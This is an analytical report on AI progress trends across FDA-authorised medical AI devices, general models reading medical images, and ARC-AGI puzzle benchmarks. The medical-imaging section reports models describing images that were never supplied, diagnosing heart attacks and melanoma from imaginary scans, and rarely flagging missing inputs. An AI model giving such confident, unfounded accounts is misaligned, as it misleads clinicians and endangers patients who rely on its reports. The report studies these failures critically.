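Alshahrani fitted an exponential curve to the yearly number of FDA authorisations from 2016 to 2025 and found growth of 35.3% a year (95% interval 27.0% to 44.3%), which means the number doubles every 2.3 years (1.9 to 2.9). The curve fits well overall, but the growth rate has fallen. The yearly number doubled every 1.5 years between 2016 and 2020, and every 3.2 years between 2020 and 2025. The FDA authorised 181 devices in the first half of 2026, only five more than in the first half of 2025, although it may still add some from that period to its list. Alshahrani concludes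 that authorisations continue to accelerate, which is true of the absolute numbers but not of the growth rate.

The cumulative total of FDA-authorised devices doubled about every two years between 2015 and 2025, but it is a poor guide to growth because it can only go up. If the FDA authorised 335 devices every year from now on, the yearly number would not grow, yet the total of 1,433 at the end of 2025 would double in a little over four years.

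The FDA also adds devices to its list retroactively, so differences between totals from different versions partly reflect these late additions. The October 2023 version had 691 entries, while the current one has 807 for the same period. Stanford HAI's figure of 258 devices for 2025 covers only the months to September. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, count 331 for the whole year, four fewer than the newest list.

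### What an authorisation proves

Each entry on the list is one FDA decision, so a product that a company updates and resubmits gets a second entry. Alshahrani estimates that the 1,614 entries represent 1,195 different devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI, and in some of these the AI only reduces noise in the image.

The route to authorisation is even weaker evidence of progress. About 96% of the entries went through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that it is better. A hundred new programs for detecting strokes, all no more accurate than existing ones, would add a hundred entries without lowering the error rate.

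Few of the devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a search for evidence on the 1,357 devices on the list in December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had results on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. The search may have missed trials that the companies didn't link to their applications. Stanford HAI counts 536 papers in 2025 that report prospective trials of medical imaging AI, up from 417 in 2024, though many of these are about research models or devices outside the United States.

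The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use a device. Many may have no way to get paid for using one. According to a mid-2024 trade report cited by IntuitionLabs, Medicare and Medicaid, the two big US public health insurance programmes, had set payments for only about ten AI devices. The number of authorised devices could keep doubling while doctors used few of them, or a handful of devices could spread quickly.

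### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

About three quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped create AlexNet, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run over the edge of a cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Almost a decade later, Xataka asked Spanish radiologists about the forecast for its article *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, and one replied that Hinton would not make a living by predicting the future.

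The forecast was wrong about jobs. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is rising steadily and will probably grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research group, counted 37,482 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and projects about 47,000 for 2055, even without additional training places. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

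Radiologists' pay suggests that demand for them exceeds supply. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so their shortage is evidence of demand for scans more than for radiologists.

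Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Some evidence supports this narrower claim. Google's program matched or beat radiologists on old mammograms by 2020, and Knowable Magazine agrees that computers now equal or exceed radiologists' performance. But the evidence for that comes from particular tasks. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that AI reads emergency X-rays of the chest and bones about as well as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor, but not as well as a specialist in the field. He also said that it creates more work than it saves, because it flags suspected problems that lead to further tests. On chest X-rays, for instance, it tends to mistake nipples for tumours.

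Ángel Morales, who coordinates the Spanish radiology society's work on AI, thinks Hinton's mistake was to treat radiology as only pattern recognition. Radiologists also weigh the patient's symptoms and history, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the result. Morales adds that European law requires a radiologist to supervise diagnostic AI. That rule explains why radiologists keep their jobs, but it isn't evidence that they are more accurate than AI, since it would apply even to a perfect program.

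Another explanation is that better and faster imaging leads doctors to order more of it. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the society, says that AI has improved the quality of scans and often increased the demand for radiologists' reports. If the number of scans grows faster than the time per scan falls, the total work increases. The 44% reduction in reading at MASAI applied to a fixed number of women, so it does not contradict him. An ageing population also needs more scans. Neither radiologist offers figures to separate the two causes.

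People and programs also make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans while radiologists find 90%. Replacing the radiologists with the program would halve the misses, from 10% to 5%. Using both would reduce them further, because radiologists would catch some of the nodules that the program overlooks. If the two made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only 0.5%.

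That calculation assumes the radiologist accepts the program's correct findings and rejects its incorrect ones. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing incorrect AI predictions.

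## General-purpose AI models reading medical images

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can answer questions about medical images even though nobody built them to detect a particular disease. On a test of 50 difficult radiology cases, the best model's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 51% in November, while specialists scored 83%. There are too few results over time to tell whether this progress is exponential. It is also unclear how much of it comes from reading images better, because models can answer many questions about medical images without being given the image.

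### How a general model handles an image

A breast cancer detector only scores mammograms for one disease. A general model that accepts images is usually a vision-language model, which combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder is a neural network that converts the image into lists of numbers. The language model, already trained on a very large amount of text, processes these numbers together with the question and writes an answer.

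The same model can therefore discuss a broken wrist, a brain scan or a photograph of a rash. It usually answers in words, so the user has no threshold to adjust.

A general model can also get the right answer from the text alone. If a question about a chest X-ray describes a lifelong smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, lung cancer is a good guess without the X-ray. So a high score can reflect medical knowledge, skill at reading images, or both.

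### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested five general-purpose models on 50 cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays). The models received one image per case, with little text to guess from, and were asked for the single most specific diagnosis. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions had submitted the cases, and two specialists chose ones that were difficult but had one clear diagnosis that a reader could work out from the image. A reverse image search found no copies of the images in public datasets, so the models had probably not memorised them.

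An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. Four radiologists and four trainees also took the test. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of a newer Google model with the same cases and prompt, run once through a website and three times through the model's programming interface (API). The table's intervals for that model come from the Wilson formula, which the original study also used.

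| Reader | Date of test or report | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2025 | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45% | 39–52% |
| o3 | August 4, 2025 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 5, 2025 | 29% | 19–39% |
| Grok-4 | August 6, 2025 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 6, 2025 | 1% | 0–3% |
| GPT-5 | August 12, 2025 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, website | November 20, 2025 | 51% | 38–64% |
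| Gemini 3.0 Pro, API | November 20, 2025 | 57% | 43–70% |

The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro beat the trainees is doubtful, because the trainees' overall score does not match their scores by type of scan. Datta and colleagues report that trainees scored 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which implies an overall score of about 56%. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored slightly below the trainees on the website and about the same as them through the API.

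### Too few points for a curve

The August 2025 tests of five models took place within nine days of each other, so the test dates give only two points in time. Ordering the best models by release date gives three: Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3.0 Pro in November. Release dates are a rough substitute for test dates, since companies sometimes update a model after its release.

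*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides two more series of scores. It tested several models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, which pair a short patient history with one or more images. On the NEJM questions, GPT-4o scored 66.9%, and o3 and GPT-5 both scored 80.9%. On the JAMA questions, GPT-4o scored 69.9%, o3 scored 84.8% and GPT-5 scored 86.6%. The next table shows how fast the log-odds of a correct answer rose between releases.

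| Test | Models and release dates | First interval, per month | Second interval, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| NEJM | GPT-4o (May 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| JAMA | GPT-4o (May 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Progress seems to speed up on RadLE and slow down on the journal questions. Three points are too few to choose between an exponential and a logistic curve, and in each series a single model determines the apparent shape.

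The RadLE estimate is also imprecise. If the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro came from independent samples of cases, the 95% interval for the monthly gain would be about 0.02 to 0.50. Both models read the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The fall in the error rate from 70% to 49% implies that errors halve about every six and a half months, or in under five months if the API score is used.

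Results from a second version of the test can't be added to the series, because it has 200 new cases and a different scoring rule. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro from 2026. No newer model tested beat the raw accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, even though accuracy on the first version had jumped in three months. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human experts on this measure, but that may be because the new cases were harder for people.

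### Medical exams without images

General models did well on written medical exams much earlier. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, without images, in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In 2023 the best score on it rose from 67.6% to 90.2%, so the error rate fell from 32.4% to 9.8%. If those two results are a year apart, the error rate halved about every seven months and the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.12 a month. The log-odds on RadLE rose at the same average rate between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

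The best models have been within ten points of a perfect MedQA score since 2023, so progress is now easier to see on harder tests. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 1% to 7% on most datasets, but by up to 26% on the written part of MedXpertQA, a newer, harder exam. The gains on some image tests, including two collections of mammograms, were about 10 to 40 percentage points. Stanford HAI reports that leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations. A Microsoft system that used o3 scored 85.5% on complex published cases, while physicians scored 20%. The physicians had to work without their usual tools, so the gap was larger than it would be in practice.

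### Answering without the image

Many studies up to 2024 found that general-purpose AI models scored no higher on medical exams when they were given the images, according to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first mainstream model to score significantly higher with images on the Japanese radiology board exam.

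Seeing the images still helped some leading models only a little. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested eight models on 233 image questions from the same exam. The most accurate, o3, got 72% right with the images and 67% without them. Only two of the eight improved significantly with the images.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used tests without telling the models. They report that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average and rarely pointed out that the images were missing. On 200 questions about images that did not exist, every leading model they tested described visual details with confidence more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose imaginary scans, it often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma.

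Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with all the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored every leading image-reading model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the test's makers wrote questions and answers. A model can therefore beat radiologists on this test without reading any X-rays, so a high score is not evidence that it can read them.

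The table gives more detail for two of the six tests. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM is the image part of MedXpertQA. Accuracy without images is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly. The "cleaned" tests contain only questions that all three models got wrong without the image.

| Test and model | With image | Without image | Cleaned test, with image |
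|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

Asadi and colleagues state that, on every test, every model scored more points without images than it gained from seeing them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. The images added about 37 points to its score on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 19 and 17 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the jump on RadLE and suggests that the newer model gets more out of images. But part of the difference may be because Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer more often when the image was missing, which would lower its score without images.

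The low scores on the cleaned tests are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. These questions have five options, so three models guessing at random would remove about half of them. The cleaning removed about three quarters. The models' guesses from the text were wrong on all the remaining questions, so a model that relies partly on the text will do unusually badly on them.

### Changing the answer options and the picture

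Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. It had apparently been using associations between each question and its usual options, which it may have learned from copies of the test online.

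With the images, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Multiple-choice scores therefore depend heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are. RadLE avoids this problem by requiring a diagnosis without offering options.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fragile associations between pictures and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the pictures, it would have kept its original answers and scored 17% or less, so it must have changed many of its answers to fit the new pictures. The new pictures may also have been harder to interpret.

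In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on models with publicly downloadable parameters. They asked the models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either matched the original on that finding or did not.

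A perfect reader would change every correct answer when the new X-ray showed the opposite finding, and none when it showed the same finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes every time, regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about as many answers when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its answers did not depend on the finding. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B used the images but changed only about half of their correct answers when the finding was reversed.

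Lotfinia and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each finding on features from an image encoder, without a language model. The classifiers had a higher average of sensitivity and specificity than all five vision-language models on questions about whether a finding was present. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The models in this study are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these results don't show what the best models can do.

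There is also evidence that commercial models can interpret medical images without help from the text. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models*, removed all background information from 208 image questions in a medical school's exams. ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 75.5% (95% interval 69.2% to 80.8%). About half of the questions showed tissue under a microscope, and about a third showed radiology images. The score is much higher than any on RadLE, probably because these were student exams.

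### Simple drawings

Models that can identify diseases in scans often haven't mastered simpler visual tasks. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten kinds of task that require little knowledge or language, covering skills such as tracking and telling shapes apart. Children aged six and seven scored 95.3 on average, and GPT-5 scored 67.3. Larger models did not reliably score higher. *BabyVision* (2026) found a similar gap on 388 basic visual questions, some of which three-year-olds can answer easily.

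Counting is another weakness. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested models on pictures with at most 20 each of triangles, squares and circles, and they still made significant errors. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on scenes with up to 50 shapes. The model gave the correct total in 96.5% of scenes, but the correct count for a specified class of shapes in only 72.0%. When shown a single shape cut out of a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to the class 95.9% of the time.

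The paper concludes that most of the counting errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes, but that doesn't follow from these figures. A model that misjudged each shape independently 4.1% of the time would judge every shape correctly in only 43% of scenes with 20 shapes. Some mistakes would cancel out in the count, but misread shapes could still explain much of the gap.

These results partly support the domain-limited hypothesis. GPT-5 scores above 80% on journal questions about real patients but does worse than a six-year-old on simple puzzles. Medical questions offer clues from the patient's history and from medical knowledge that abstract drawings almost entirely lack. But failing at puzzles doesn't prove that a model can't read scans, since the two tasks may require different visual skills.

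### From test scores to clinical work

Every RadLE case includes a disease, and someone has already chosen the image that shows it, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole scan, often hundreds of images. Because it includes no healthy patients, RadLE can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm, and its scores can't be compared with the sensitivity and specificity of the breast cancer programs in clinical trials.

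*ABRA* (2026) comes closer to a radiologist's work by having models operate the software that displays scans. Eight models scored between 0.84 and 1.00 out of 1 at marking findings when they were told what the scans showed, but between 0.00 and 0.25 when they had to find the abnormalities themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.00 to 0.02, and GPT-5.4 from 0.98 to 0.03. The models could use the tools well but could rarely locate the abnormalities. A model that can name a disease, as RadLE requires, may therefore be unable to show where it is.

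Clinics also need a system that can detect when its answer would be unreliable. The second version of RadLE lets readers answer "I don't know", which scores zero, and deducts points for confident mistakes. Human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate but scored lower. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

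Withholding the scan is a simple test of the same ability. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models blank images, unrelated photographs or no image, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. When rating the suspicion of cancer, the InternVL and Qwen models chose that option in 75% to 100% of cases, but MedGemma never chose it for an unrelated photograph. In a hospital, a model could therefore write a convincing report on a scan that failed to upload.

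Few studies test models under such conditions. According to Stanford HAI, nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data. Rising scores on image tests are a reason to run clinical trials of general models, but they can't show whether patients would be better off.

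## Visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests

In the ARC-AGI tests, a system must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Every puzzle has its own rule, whereas a face or tumour detector learns one task from thousands of labelled pictures. Scores on the first version, released in 2019, stayed near 20% for years and then rose steeply in 2024. On the second version, the error rate halved about every four months on average between May 2025 and July 2026, though unevenly. On the third version, a set of games, the best score under the standard setup rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The model that scored 62.7% reached 99.9% under a different setup.

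### A small puzzle

Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. In this invented example, letters stand for coloured squares and dots for empty ones.

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

B . .     . . B       . R .     . R .       . . .
. . .  →  . . .       . . .  →  . . .       Y . .  →  ?
. . G     G . .       . . .     . . .       . B .
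```

The first demonstration fits either a quarter turn clockwise or a left-to-right flip. The second rules out the turn, which would have moved the red square to the right side. The simplest remaining rule is the flip, so in the answer the yellow square moves to the right and the blue one stays put. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, a program that plays Go superbly after millions of games may have a lot of skill but little intelligence.

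Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand, published 400 and kept 600 for testing, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and its few demonstrations are too little data for ordinary training. The puzzles use no words and assume only basic ideas, such as that an object stays in one piece.

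Language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the rule, but not that it can see well. This may partly explain why models can do well on these puzzles and still miscount shapes in a picture.

### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to 2026

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first contest. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. Most entrants used the same approach for the next three years, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts scores below 20% until 2024.

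Test-time training reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. This method briefly trains a neural network on a puzzle's own demonstrations before the network answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists 55.5% for the winning team, MindsAI. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines this result but does not accept it as proof of general intelligence. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Language models that answer without such steps still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

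The error rate fell from 80% in 2020 to 44.5% in the 2024 contest, which implies a halving time of more than five years. Within weeks, o3 lowered it to 12.5%, though without the hardware limits imposed on contest entries. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an error rate of 2.5%, so errors had halved about every eight months since o3. With so few errors left, the test can measure little further progress.

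### The S-curve on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the new puzzles, and the foundation kept only the ones that people could solve.

The table shows leading scores. The December figure comes from IntuitionLabs, and the September figure is OpenAI's own. The fourth column shows what the error rate would have been if it had halved every 3.8 months between May 2025 and July 2026.

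| Date | Score | Error rate | Steady halving | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 97% | −3.5 |
| December 2025 | 54.2% | 45.8% | 27% | 0.2 |
| February 2026 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 19% | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 19% | 1.7 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2.9 |

The raw score follows an S-curve. It rose by about 7 points a month until December, then 15 points a month until February, and less than 2 points a month after that.

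The steady curve predicts the September result well but misses the December result by 19 points. Between successive best results, the error rate's halving time was 6.5 months, then 1.3, 4.8 and 3.4. The first halving time is long partly because a system with a very low score can improve greatly while its error rate barely falls. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 17.6%, almost six times the May 2025 score, but the error rate fell only from 97% to 82%.

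Log-odds avoid this problem, and they show a slowdown. They rose by 0.5 a month until December and by 0.8 a month from December to February, but by only about 0.2 a month after that. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to fully explain the slowdown. Even if 3% of the puzzles were impossible to solve, log-odds measured against a ceiling of 97% would have risen by only about 0.2 a month between February and July. But February's score of 84.6% may have been unusually high, and developers may have turned to the next test, which appeared in March.

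### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones build on what the player learned earlier.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for that level is

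S = (h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI can score slightly more than 100% on a level by taking fewer actions than the human, but it can't score more than 100% on a whole game. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a player who completes only the first three scores at most 40%.

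Humans can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed every level. But OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often saw what a single action did but failed to work out the general rule. They also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, and sometimes finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next one.

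Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

From March to July, the best score doubled about every three weeks. The next doubling took almost six weeks. The score's log-odds rose at a nearly steady pace, about 1.1 a month before July and 1.0 after, as they would on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Three points can't establish such a curve, though, and the score depends on how many actions an AI takes as well as which levels it solves. An AI that solved every level could raise its score from 25% to 100% just by halving its actions. ARC Prize reports that this rarely happens, because leading models that understand a game usually play it about as efficiently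 as people do.

The scoring rule also changed soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the March version, which compared the AI with the second-best of ten human players. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under that rule. The foundation's April revision uses a more typical successful player for the comparison, and the same model scores 0.50%. The easier comparison probably explains at least part of the increase.

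### The effect of the setup

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes the model's moves to the game. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn because its earlier reasoning was not preserved. It also lost access to its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the model with its reasoning preserved and with summaries in place of deleted moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

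ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the hidden games. The table shows results for some of the settings that control how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's context management, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. At maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

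A trend line can be badly wrong if it mixes scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On those figures, the gap to a perfect score halved almost ten times between the two models, but it halved only 1.3 times when both used the standard harness.

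Neither setup is clearly better overall. The standard harness tests all companies' models the same way, but without memory features that customers normally have. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the test. For measuring a trend, the standard harness is better because it has results from March onwards, though its early scores may understate what the models could do with better memory.

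Software made for particular games can have an even larger effect. With a harness that researchers built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness.

### Spending

A chart of record scores usually shows the best result at any price, so a rise can come from better models, larger budgets or both. Commercial models had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. The winner of that year's contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24%, but contest entries must run on fixed hardware.

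Scores under the contest's limits have risen much more slowly since then. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) combined Nvidia's system with a program that uses no neural network and scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. The contest results alone look like the early part of a slow curve, while the scores of commercial models look like a nearly complete S-curve.

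More spending doesn't always buy a higher score. In the standard harness, Astra's best run cost about $26,000, and its run without extra reasoning cost almost $50,000. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra was more efficient than people by the test's measure, which counts actions but not computation.

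### Targeted training

Chollet's design prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. They can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours that the numbers stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much they raised its score.

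A system doesn't need broad ability to score well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network, with 75 million parameters, that learned only from ARC data in about four hours on a single graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

The evidence on ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers it plausible that the model was trained specifically for it. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

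The maker of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better logical reasoning. Both may be right, since practice on many games could improve reasoning in that kind of game. The smaller gain on Witness supports the domain-limited hypothesis, but it comes from one private test.

### Bursts and saturation across thousands of benchmarks

ARC-AGI's history resembles that of many other tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) charts when 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing appeared and how close their best scores had come to saturation. A large share quickly approached saturation, and many others were never widely used. Progress on particular tasks often came in unforeseen bursts.

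Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose in a burst after four slow years, and ARC-AGI-2 approached saturation within about a year and a half. But ARC-AGI is famous and offers large prizes, so developers work on it far harder than on most benchmarks. Its scores have probably risen faster than scores on tests that few people try to beat.

### Whether short S-curves add up to one trend

AI systems have improved faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. The best score took about five years to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-1, nine months on ARC-AGI-2, and between four and six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. This looks like acceleration, but the later tests also attracted more money and more deliberate practice, and each step up in difficulty may have been smaller than the one before.

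Scores on new versions also start low by design, because the test's makers looked for puzzles that people could solve and current models could not. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes how each version responded to weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one. The drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 to 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March therefore reflects the choice of puzzles, not a loss of ability. Replacing the test in this way can produce one S-curve after another whether the underlying progress is speeding up, steady or slowing down.

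Joining the curves requires a common scale. One method uses systems that have taken both tests, and measures how much harder the second test is by the difference in their log-odds. If that difference were the same for every system, an analyst could shift one curve by that amount to continue the other.

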